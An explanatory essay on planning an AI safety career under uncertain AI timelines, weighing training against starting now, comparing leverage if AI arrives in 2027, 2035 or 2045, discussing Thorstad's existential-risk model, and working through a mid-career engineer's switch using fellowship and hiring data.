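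The risk of losing a skill to AI can matter more than the arrival date. Suppose the student accepts Ord's 80 percent but also thinks that, even if transformative AI hasn't arrived in five years, there is a 50 percent chance that AI will have made their skill worthless. Training then keeps only 40 percent of its value. The two risks also tend to come together, because a world in which AI learns research skills quickly is likely to have short timelines. As an illustration, when Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

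Starting now doesn't avoid the risk that AI will automate the student's work, because students and AI can both learn coding and routine experiments quickly. In August, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimated a 60 percent chance that AI could replace a leading company's software engineers by January 2030 if nobody slows its development.

Todd gives a reason for more optimism. When AI does most of a job, the remaining part often becomes more valuable because it limits how much gets done. Software engineers now have AI agents that write a great deal of code, and some say they are busier than before because somebody has to review it. Todd expects the value of a skill to rise most if:

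- AI finds it hard to do completely
- it makes AI more useful
- society could use much more of what it produces
- other people find it hard to learn

By these criteria, a student should put less effort into running standard experiments and more into choosing problems, checking results and managing people. Skill in these tasks stops being an advantage once AI can do them as well.

### A PhD, a fellowship or leaving university

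A student who started university in 2026 and spends four years on a degree and five on a PhD will finish in 2035. Ord's forecast implies a somewhat better than even chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then. Kokotajlo's March forecast implies a 24 to 37 percent chance that his own milestone won't have been reached, and he has since moved to earlier dates.

These figures understate the value of a PhD that produces useful work along the way. A doctoral student can publish safety research in their second year, whereas a book has little effect before publication. The full discount applies only to benefits that need the finished degree, such as a university post. A student with short timelines who still wants a PhD should therefore look for a supervisor and a topic that allow early results, and be willing to leave if a better post comes up.

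Short timelines reduce the value of fellowships much less than the value of years of training. Todd describes programmes lasting from three months to two years that train people for the field as fast as possible. Ord gives about a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within three years, so on his forecast a one-year fellowship loses only a few percent of its value. Fellows also often do real research or policy work while they learn. The main obstacle is getting in, since many people apply for each place.

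That obstacle matters for anyone thinking of leaving university. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate recalls asking friends who were considering it, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate encouraged those who had a full-time job in AI safety but was hesitant about those who planned to study alone and look for work. The graduate considers university a good "waiting room" because students can build skills and apply repeatedly without leaving a gap in their CV. Similarly, a reply to an undergraduate in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* strongly discourages almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out unless they have an excellent alternative.

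Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has no plans to return. Jurkovic told Forbes that if AI will automate someone's career by the end of the decade, every year at college shortens that career by a year. This is true only if the student does nothing useful at college and could get useful work outside.

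The Harvard graduate's experience shows that a student can do a lot without dropping out. They avoided almost all time-consuming courses except plainly useful ones, such as linear algebra and introductory statistics, and used the time for supervised safety research, part-time work and recruiting other students. They estimate that designing their own degree saved hundreds of hours. They now think they skipped slightly too much, because their current work needs more advanced statistics than they learned. As an international student, they also needed a degree to stay in the US, so if they had dropped out, they would have lost the ability to stay as well as the training.

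### When a person's impact peaks

How long to train also depends on how much a person can still improve. Todd uses three timelines to think about this:

- **Fast:** people at the leading AI companies are right, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030.
- **Slightly slower:** the same thing happens, but bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s.
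- **Plateau:** current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress may stall for several decades.

People gain more from building skills and exploring careers when timelines are longer. Todd mentions an argument for acting as if the fast timeline were certain, since the world would then be least prepared and each person's work might count for more. But a student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, so they can do much more on the slightly slower timeline. Weighing both considerations, he concludes that most people should plan for dates somewhat later than the fast timeline.

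In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd suggests asking when your own impact will peak rather than exactly when AGI will arrive. He told 80,000 Hours that the peak comes where a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of extra work on AI. More precisely, another year of training is worthwhile as long as it raises ability by a larger percentage than the delay reduces the value of that extra work.

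Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in any given year, and that the growing number of people in the field makes each person's work worth 10 percent less each year. Waiting a year leaves 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the value. Training has to raise the person's ability by about 23 percent to make up for that. A first-year student can easily manage that, and may be able to for several years. An official who has spent twenty years in government probably can't, and should use the influence they already have. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, draws the same contrast between a new graduate and a senior official. This contrast supports Delaney's advice that people with the same forecast should prepare for different dates.

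A high enough chance that AI arrives early favours starting now, even for the student. If that chance is 50 percent within the year, a year of training has to more than double the student's ability to justify the wait. A complete beginner might double their ability in a year of intensive study, but not every year. The rule also ignores what people learn at work, so it makes training look somewhat better than it is. A student who can already get a job with a good mentor should count that job as training too.

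### Plans that work on more than one timeline

A student's forecast may change several times before they graduate. As a first-year student, the Harvard graduate expected AGI in 20 years. By their final year they expected it in three, and they later revised that to five. Jurkovic also changed his forecast, returning to an earlier median of around the end of 2027, according to a November 2026 note on *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. A four-year plan that makes sense under only one of these forecasts could look wrong within two years.

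The student could also stay at university and do safety research part time. Suppose this mixed plan achieves 2 units of impact on short timelines and 40 on medium timelines, where full-time training would achieve 50. The mixed plan then has the highest expected impact only if the probability of short timelines is between about 83 and 93 percent. Below that range, full-time training is better, and above it, starting now is better.

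If full-time training achieves only 10 units on medium timelines, and the mixed plan 8, the mixed plan is best between 50 and 67 percent. So splitting one's effort makes most sense for someone who is already close to the break-even point. A whole field has more reason to spread its efforts, because the hundredth person preparing for 2027 probably adds less than the first person preparing for 2035. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety already put too much effort into early dates, though he admits he doesn't know everything they are doing. If he is right, a student who trains for longer fills a gap.

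Training for later dates should also be less specific. Ord points out that neither large language models nor the transformer, the design they are built on, existed nine years before he wrote. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different balance of power between the US and China, and much stronger public feeling about AI. A student who spends years learning the details of one company's safety policy or one current bill may find them irrelevant. Statistics, clear writing and experience of running a team are more likely to be useful, and a good command of Chinese could help with international negotiations at any of these dates.

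Some choices take so little time away from training that they are worth making under almost any forecast of AI timelines. A student can spend the summer on a fellowship instead of an unrelated job, or write a thesis on AI safety that also counts towards their degree. If a full-time offer comes up, they can ask for a leave of absence before considering dropping out.

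## Forethought's comparison of AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045

A student who trains for later dates gives up most of what they could do if AI comes early. How much they lose depends on what one person can achieve at each date. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, a research organisation, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three dates by *leverage*, the expected effect of a given effort if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. They deliberately did not consider which date is most likely.

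MacAskill and Taylor accept that if AI arrives at the earliest dates, few people will be working on the problem and the risk of takeover will be greater. People often argue from these two points that leverage is highest in that case, so everyone should prepare for it. MacAskill and Taylor think the points are less conclusive than people suppose.

### The three scenarios

In the three scenarios, companies have fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A *takeoff*, a period of very rapid progress, follows.

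If transformative AI arrived by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very probably build it first. The world would look much as it did when the note came out, with little use of AI outside the software industry and no binding international agreement. The takeoff would probably come from better software and move fast. One company or government could then gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody else could resist it. AI safety groups would be fairly rich because of investments in AI companies, but would have too little time to spend most of the money well.

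By 2035, the US would probably still lead, though China could be ahead, especially if it had learned to make its own advanced chips. Governments and companies would have had years to get used to AI and its side effects, such as propaganda and a higher risk of engineered pandemics. By 2045, the US and China would be about equally likely to lead. A slower takeoff might also give people a long period to use human-level AI for safety work while still controlling it.

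MacAskill and Taylor expect later takeoffs to be slower for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and the fastest of these feedback loops will probably be the first to run without people. Second, if each improvement is hard to make, the takeoff starts later and moves more slowly.

Different projects suit different arrival dates. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives in 2027. Outreach to high-school students takes years to have an effect, and so does supporting a candidate for state office who might later reach a national one.

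### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

A person can improve the long-term future by making a takeover less likely, or by making the future better in case no takeover happens. MacAskill and Taylor write each as a product:

**Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover**

**Trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover**

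Preventing a coup that uses AI, for instance, would have trajectory impact.

Forethought pictures the expected value of the future as the area of a rectangle. The height is the chance of avoiding takeover, and the width is the value of the future if people do avoid it. Work against takeover adds a strip along the top, which is longer if the rectangle is wider, and trajectory work adds a strip down the side, which is longer if the rectangle is taller.

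Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80 percent, and a future without takeover would be worth 50 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 100. The area is 0.8 × 50, or 40. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.5, and making that future one point better adds 0.8. If the future without takeover were worth only 20, the same reduction in risk would add 0.2.

The usual argument for focusing on short timelines is based only on how much a person can reduce the risk. Someone who lowers the chance of AI takeover in 2027 achieves much less than the reduction in risk suggests if a small group seizes power a year later.

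### How much risk one person can remove

Preparing for AI in 2027 is more neglected, which is a reason to prioritise it. Delaney adds that people can better predict the circumstances of an early takeoff, because they know which companies will probably be involved and roughly how the AI will work. Switching from short-term plans to long-term ones if 2027 passes without a takeoff is also easier than the reverse, although some long-term work, such as building a community, can't catch up if it starts late.

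Longer timelines give people more time to multiply their resources. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large after eight more years and 5.6 to 55 times as large after eighteen. Few movements keep growing at 25 percent a year for eighteen years, and they acknowledge that this one could fizzle out or drift away from its values.

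A larger community wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk more. Governments and other institutions would also have had longer to notice the danger and spend money on it, so they might deal with much of the risk anyway. The risk would probably also be lower to begin with, leaving less to remove.

A person's view of how dangerous AI is can favour focusing on either short or long timelines. If takeover is unlikely overall, Delaney argues, most of the cases in which it happens may be ones where AI arrives unusually early, which favours working on those. If takeover is very likely, the worlds that survive may mostly be ones where AI arrives late, and extra effort might do more there. He leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests planning for the date by which there is a 30 percent chance that AI has arrived.

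### What avoiding takeover would be worth

MacAskill and Taylor initially thought the future would probably be better on longer timelines, because a very early takeoff seemed so chaotic. A slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and more help from AI, and the world would have up to eighteen more years of progress in science and philosophy. But authoritarian countries, especially China, would probably have more influence. There would also be more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could strike before superintelligence could help prevent it.

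Forethought tries to weigh these effects in an appendix. There, it treats the value of the future as the chance of a near-best future and considers whether people would meet four conditions over roughly the next century. Each percentage in the table is conditional on no takeover having happened and on the conditions in the rows above it being met.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
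|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Stated total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

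For 2027, Taylor's total is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. Both authors set the chance of a near-best future, if people meet all four conditions, to 1 at every date because they had no strong opinion on how it changes. The true chance may be lower, so the totals can be used to compare dates but not as forecasts.

**Extreme concentration of power** means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor gives China a 10 percent chance of a decisive advantage if AI arrives in 2027, and the US an 85 percent chance. Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50 percent if China has the advantage and 22 percent if the US does. The total risk is therefore 5 + 18.7, or about 24 percent, which leaves the 76 percent chance of avoiding it shown in the table. If AI arrives in 2045, China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50 percent and the American risk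 of a coup falls to 7 percent, so nearly all the danger comes from China.

For AI arriving in 2035, MacAskill gives a 75 percent chance that some country gains a decisive advantage, and an 80 percent chance that the US rather than China wins the race. If the risk of extreme concentration of power is 10 percent in the US and 50 percent in China, the overall risk is 0.75 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 13.5 percent.

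**Other catastrophes**, mainly war and biological weapons, make little difference to either total. The risk rises slowly with later dates because the dangerous period lasts longer. Policies and medical defences should improve in the meantime, but more people would also have the means to make a weapon.

**Good enough values** are those that would lead to near-best ones after careful reflection. MacAskill and Taylor disagree most on this point. MacAskill thinks that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that one should do the most good for everyone, may meet this standard. He also points out that even if more than 20 people share power, they could still be a very small group, which makes it less likely that any of them has such values. Taylor worries that people in 2027 would hastily lock in values that are not quite right.

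Reflection could fail if people fixed their values too early or if corrupting ideas spread. Cooperation could fail if groups with different values threatened each other instead of trading, or if a majority banned what a minority cared about most. An open society seems more likely to avoid these problems, but both authors take seriously the possibility that harmful ideas spread by AI would overwhelm it. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about these numbers.

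### The 29 and 54 percent rules

Takeover impact is higher in 2027 if the reduction in risk then, multiplied by the value of the future then, beats the same product for 2035. This gives a simple test:

**Risk reduction in 2027 ÷ risk reduction in 2035 > value of the future in 2035 ÷ value of the future in 2027**

The right-hand side is 0.27 ÷ 0.21, or about 1.29, for Taylor and 0.068 ÷ 0.044, or about 1.54, for MacAskill. Short timelines therefore have higher leverage only for someone who can reduce the risk by at least 29 percent more if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035, on Taylor's numbers, or 54 percent more on MacAskill's. For example, a researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one in ten million in 2035 would need to reduce it by 1.29 or 1.54 in ten million in 2027.

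The comparison with 2045 appears to contain an arithmetic error. Taylor's four factors for that year (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40) multiply to 0.157 instead of the stated 0.14, and MacAskill's multiply to 0.042 instead of 0.043. Forethought concludes that a person needs to achieve a 58 to 93 percent greater reduction in risk in 2045 than in 2035 for the later date to be better. The corrected range is about 62 to 75 percent. The order of the three dates stays the same for both Taylor and MacAskill, though MacAskill's totals for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

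Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the conditions about values and reflection. For Taylor, the lower risk of extreme concentration makes 2035 about 5 percent better, while good enough values add 14 percent and reflection adds 10. For MacAskill, the figures are 8, 22 and 21 percent. Taylor describes the numbers for values and reflection as illegible guesses. If those two conditions were equally likely to hold in 2027 and 2035, the later date would be only about 4 percent better for Taylor and 6 percent better for MacAskill.

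The low value for 2045 depends heavily on how people would use a Chinese lead. If Taylor had also used the American coup risk for China, the first factor for 2045 would be about 94 percent and the total about 0.20, close to the total for 2027.

MacAskill and Taylor call their work a rough research note and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have led them to rate short timelines as the most valuable. They put less weight on their numbers than on the point that people need to consider the value of success at all. Arguably, this point matters less to someone who mainly wants to keep people alive. A takeover that killed everyone would kill about as many people in 2027 as in 2035, so that person can mostly just compare how much they could reduce the risk in each case.

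### Who should prepare for which date

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well pass the test for 2027. If time is short, the field will lack skilled people more than money, and there won't be time to train many newcomers before the takeoff. A researcher who already knows the field and the people in it may be able to do 50% more good if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035, when others could take their place.

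The note advises funders, however, to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in a year or two, because new organisations need time to hire staff and start work. With until 2035, funders could increase their spending more gradually. They might also be able to pay for human-level AI researchers, which, unlike human staff, can be copied as many times as the budget allows. Overall, the note puts the highest leverage for reducing takeover risk in scenarios 2 to 10 years away, with direct work at the shorter end and funding at the longer end.

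People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover should tentatively focus on AI arriving in 2045, because their work matters only if takeover is avoided, and a slower takeoff probably makes that easier. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60 percent with AI arriving in 2027 and 90 percent with AI arriving in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much in the later case. On the other hand, current AI systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human text and pick up a good understanding of human values. Later systems might learn in some other way, such as by playing strategy games from scratch.

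It is uncertain whether a person could improve the future as much in 2045 as in 2027. They would understand the problems better and probably have more resources. But AI safety researchers currently have close links with the leading companies, and some work at them. They would have less say over a government project, and less still over a Chinese one. In the example above, someone whose influence fell by more than a third between 2027 and 2045 would do better to prepare for 2027. A fall of a third would be quite small for someone who now works at one of the companies.

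### Combining leverage with probability

The decision depends on how likely each date is as well as on leverage. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should give 2027 more weight even if their leverage there is a third lower. In *Timelines to what?*, the forum writer tlevin (2026) combines the two for a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy.

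The calculation uses the dates of the decisions that will shape transformative AI's effects, rather than a single date for transformative AI, because many of these decisions come some years before or after any milestone. The shares come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. For leverage, tlevin assumes that work before 2029 is worth three times as much as work from 2029 to 2036, and that work after 2036 is worth a third as much as work in that middle period. The last column multiplies each share by its leverage and rescales the results to total 100 percent.

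| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The degree makes the person 40 percent more effective from 2029 to 2036 and makes no difference after that. Without leverage, someone who skips the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 over the years to 2036. Someone who takes it misses the early decisions but scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 on the rest, so taking the degree is slightly better. With leverage, skipping it is better, scoring 87 compared with about 60.

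The result changes if early work is worth more than 1.2 times as much as later work. The multiplier of 3 is much higher but very uncertain. It comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says the numbers may be totally wrong.

The multiplier covers risk reduction but not the value of the future afterwards. Dividing it by Taylor's 1.29 or MacAskill's 1.54 lowers it to about 2.3 or 1.9, which still favours skipping the degree for someone who wants to prevent takeover. For someone who wants to work on the years after takeover has been avoided, early leverage may be below 1.2, which would make doing the degree the better choice.

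Greenblatt's 15 percent estimate also predates METR's report on Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to expect fully automated research in 2027. Anyone who accepts their forecast should put more weight on the early period, which further weakens the case for the degree.

### If the danger does not end

Takeover impact depends on how much future there is to protect. Many people who work on existential risk, which includes human extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, think both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, because people who believe humanity is in great danger should expect it to have rather little future.

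His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v, and every century the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

**v × (1 − r) ÷ r**

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 percent.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r, counting this century and everything that may follow. The reduction is therefore worth f × v, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth half a century, the same as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. But a reduction of one percentage point is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20 percent as when it is 2 percent, because at the higher risk humanity will probably die out soon afterwards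 anyway.

*High risk, low reward* also tests more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly over time, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth this century is worth half of the present century. Without such growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the *time of perils* hypothesis as the view that risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period. Thorstad models it with a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and a much lower, constant risk afterwards. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

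| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the safety afterwards almost complete. Thorstad argues that a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. If they faced that risk every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and should try to enjoy the time they had.

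Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect a short dangerous period and finds none convincing. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees no sign that this would reduce the risk enough. Rich societies may spend more on safety as extra consumption becomes less valuable, but new safety technology can bring dangers of its own. People may settle other planets, but a few colonists on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

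He sets aside a fourth reason, that AI could end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a large omission for anyone choosing a career in AI safety. Aligned superintelligence might detect a new virus before it spread, or help rival countries enforce a treaty, and it might arrive within decades instead of centuries. Even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance of two centuries of danger followed by a risk of 0.01 percent should value the one-tenth reduction in risk at about 16 centuries.

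This reply is awkward for MacAskill and Taylor because the example in *High risk, low reward* is an AI that ends the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity. If fewer than 20 people directed that entity, Forethought would count the result as a failure. Civilisation would then be safe for a very long time, but it might also be badly governed for that long. The future would be both safe and good only if power stayed divided, perhaps because several countries used AI to reach a stable agreement.

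Their appendix also counts only what goes wrong in roughly the next century. If serious danger continued long after that, all three futures would be worth less. But if their value fell by the same proportion, the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 would not change, and neither would the advice on which date to prepare for.

Thorstad's argument matters more for the choice between AI safety and another field. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for people alive today, and the earlier estimate that a safety worker saves 800 lives counted only those people. He challenges anyone who would switch from malaria work to AI safety, despite being a poor fit, because a million future generations might depend on AI safety. That person also has to believe that humanity will soon become very safe.

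## A mid-career applicant deciding whether AI safety suits them

Someone can accept that AI safety is the most important field and still do more good elsewhere. Take a civil engineer who has spent fifteen years on flood defences and now manages a team of 30. She is good at her job but has never trained a neural network, and she doesn't know whether anyone in AI safety would hire her.

### Ability, comparative advantage and the next-best candidate

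Her **absolute ability** in a role is how much she would get done in it. Her **comparative advantage** also depends on what she and other people could do instead. Suppose that in a year she could produce 5 units of research or 10 units of management, and that a recent machine learning graduate could produce 4 units of research or 2 of management. If she does research and the graduate manages, they produce 5 units of research and 2 of management. If they swap, they produce 4 units of research and 10 of management. She should therefore manage, even though she is the better researcher.

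As with the surgeon whose post someone else would have filled, her advantage over the next-best candidate can be small even if she is very able. SPAR, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, so those accepted may be little better than those rejected. But her present employer would also replace her, perhaps with someone almost as good, so a fair comparison subtracts the replacement's work from hers in both jobs.

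People easily mistake their standing among friends for comparative advantage. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) argued that many effective altruists avoided technical research because they knew people who were better at it, and chose policy or philosophy because they compared well with others there. If research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, someone who adds 0.01 percent to the world's research does more good than someone who adds 0.1 percent to its policy work. By the same reasoning, the engineer might do more good as a mediocre safety worker than as an excellent flood engineer, if the difference in importance is large enough.

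### A two-year calculation

Count a year of her present work as 1. Suppose that skilled work in AI safety is worth 5 times as much, but that she would be only a quarter as productive there. A year of safety work is then worth 5 × 0.25, or 1.25. To get a job, she resigns and searches full time for six months, with a 30 percent chance of success. If she fails, she goes back to flood defence for the remaining 18 months. Her expected total is:

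**0.3 × (1.5 × 1.25) + 0.7 × (1.5 × 1) = 1.61**

Staying where she is gives 2. If safety work is worth 20 times as much, a year of it is worth 5 and the search gives 3.3. The search and staying are worth the same when safety work is worth about 8.4 times as much.

She could also search in the evenings and keep her job. Suppose this takes a year instead of six months and has the same chance of success.

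| Plan | Safety work worth 5 times as much | Safety work worth 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in flood defence | 2 | 2 |
| Search full time for six months | 1.61 | 3.3 |
| Search alongside the job for a year | 2.08 | 3.2 |
| Search alongside the job, and do 10% less work that year | 1.98 | 3.1 |

Keeping her job while she searches removes most of the risk. Resigning to search is the best plan only if safety work is worth more than about 17 times as much as her current work. Below that, the extra six months in the new field don't make up for the impact she loses if the search fails. The full-time figures also assume that her old post is still open. If she needs another six months to find an equivalent one, the 1.61 falls to 1.26.

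The kind of job matters even more. She might be a quarter as productive as she is now if she became a researcher, but three quarters if she managed researchers. A year of safety work as a manager would be worth 3.75 even at the lower multiple. Searching full-time would then be worth 2.7 and searching in the evenings 2.8, both more than staying.

Two years leaves little time to benefit from a career change. With the original figures, the full-time search is worthwhile only if she expects to work for more than about seven years afterwards, so someone with short timelines has less reason to leave their job for one where they would be much less productive.

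### How much people differ

Any estimate of the engineer's productivity in a new field is a guess, and there is little direct evidence on how much productivity varies among AI safety workers. tlevin assumes that career impact is very fat-tailed, meaning a few people account for much of the total. Scientific citations follow that pattern, with a small share of papers receiving most of them. But fame and fashionable topics also attract citations, so citation counts exaggerate differences in ability.

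Mentors at MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, gave fellows an average rating between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts, and roughly 25 to 35 percent of fellows counted as high quality (MATS, 2026). These ratings can't settle the question either, because MATS had already selected the fellows, and a scale that ends at 10 can't show that one person achieves ten times as much as another.

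If output is very unequal, most people are below average. Suppose nine of ten researchers each produce 1 unit and the other produces 11. The average is 2, so by 80,000 Hours' definition the nine have a personal fit of 0.5 and the top researcher 5.5. Someone with a one in ten chance of being the top researcher has an expected fit of 1, but more than half of that comes from the unlikely case. In such a field, finding out early whether someone is a top researcher is very valuable.

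### What selection tests can predict

Early tests are poor predictors of how well someone will do in AI safety. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. The applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Each analysis had only 55 to 67 fellows and several predictors, so even these figures probably overstate how well applications predict ratings. But mentors never rated the people MATS turned away, so applications may be better at identifying those who would clearly struggle than at ranking those who get in.

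A plausible measure can be misleading. In three cohorts, applicants who did well on a timed coding test were more likely to get in, but fellows' scores had almost no correlation with their mentors' ratings.

A test in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction only modestly predicted whom mentors would choose. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026), applicants whom mentors wanted outscored those they didn't in 63 percent of random pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 62 percent for MATS's ordinary application score on the same people. Mentors wanted 47 percent of applicants in the top band of test scores and 12 percent of those in the bottom band. These figures measure agreement with the mentors' choices, and nobody yet knows how well those applicants will do.

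Some rejections are mistakes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes how SPAR sent its writer an email rejecting them from every project. Both mentors who had interviewed the writer then got in touch, surprised by the rejection, and the writer joined after contacting the organisers.

A rejection should therefore lower the engineer's estimate of her fit only a little. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she would be a good fit, and that a competitive programme accepts 15 percent of good fits and 2 percent of poor ones. One rejection lowers her estimate to 46 percent, and five lower it to 33 percent if the decisions are independent. The drop should be smaller if the programmes look for the same credentials, because they may all overlook her for the same reason.

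### Why a field with thousands of applicants lacks staff

MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, its largest, or 5.7 percent (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). Applications rose about 70 percent from the previous cohort (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2026). *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time in the whole field in 2025, some 600 of them on technical safety. Even if that estimate is too low, the number of applicants to this one fellowship was a large fraction of the field's workforce.

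Other programmes are also selective. SPAR accepted around 18 percent of applicants in one recent cohort, and Pivotal, another research fellowship, expects to accept about 3.5 percent.

Yet employers report that they can't find staff. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists the people in shortest supply:

- research managers, who organise projects and support the researchers
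- executives with experience of strategy, management or operations
- founders, communicators and people who help the field grow
- mid-career professionals who can oversee both staff and AI systems
- support staff, such as operations managers

80,000 Hours adds that someone who has managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could make a big difference at a leading organisation, even without much experience of AI. The engineer fits this description almost exactly. A good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. Most people who care about AI safety want to do the research themselves, which leaves fewer candidates for the jobs that support it.

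MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the shortage exists partly because a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore choose people who need almost no supervision, and turn away promising beginners even when they have the money to hire them. MATS itself planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows in summer 2026 (*Summer 2026*), so it could hardly admit a thousand more people without finding many more mentors. A manager who takes over some of the supervision contributes her own work and makes room for juniors.

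These two accounts are not independent, since 80,000 Hours drew on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and advised on its interviews. But job advertisements support them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that only 6 percent of the posts advertised by eight AI safety organisations were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had an explicitly senior title.

Interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggest that the engineer may have trouble getting hired, and that a shortage of senior people is not the only reason posts stay empty for months. The interviewees were 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or help them recruit. One organisation had 670 applications for a single special projects post, and another hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to go further.

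This is partly because some organisations would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. They have some reason to worry, since one found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. But the safeguards take a lot of time. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team.

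Employers also have trouble judging experience from outside the field. They recognise the fellowships, conferences and vocabulary of AI safety more easily than fifteen years of flood defence. A reader who had spent more than 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for the work. The reader objected that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information. The engineer may face the same prejudice.

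So the field can reject most would-be researchers and still lack managers, because few of the people rejected have managed anything and organisations are slow to trust those who have. This makes her advantage over the next-best candidate hard to estimate. If a post would otherwise stay empty for six months, everything she achieves in that time is extra, but if the organisation is about to choose from 20 qualified people, she may add very little.

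### The three-month route and the people who stop

An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people about working on AI risk thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can make the move within three months. The first step is a couple of dozen hours of reading, which takes roughly seven weeks at about half an hour a day. By the end, the engineer should be able to talk to a professional for 30 minutes and show that she understands the main problems and a few proposed solutions. She should also have at least a tentative view on how fast AI may progress and which organisations have sensible plans.

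She then compares her skills with job advertisements and tries small projects that take a weekend or a few evenings. She publishes the results, asks for criticism and meets people who do the work. She should apply before she feels ready. Perhaps a quarter of her applications should go to ambitious choices, half to her main target and the rest to jobs outside the field that would teach her a skill she lacks.

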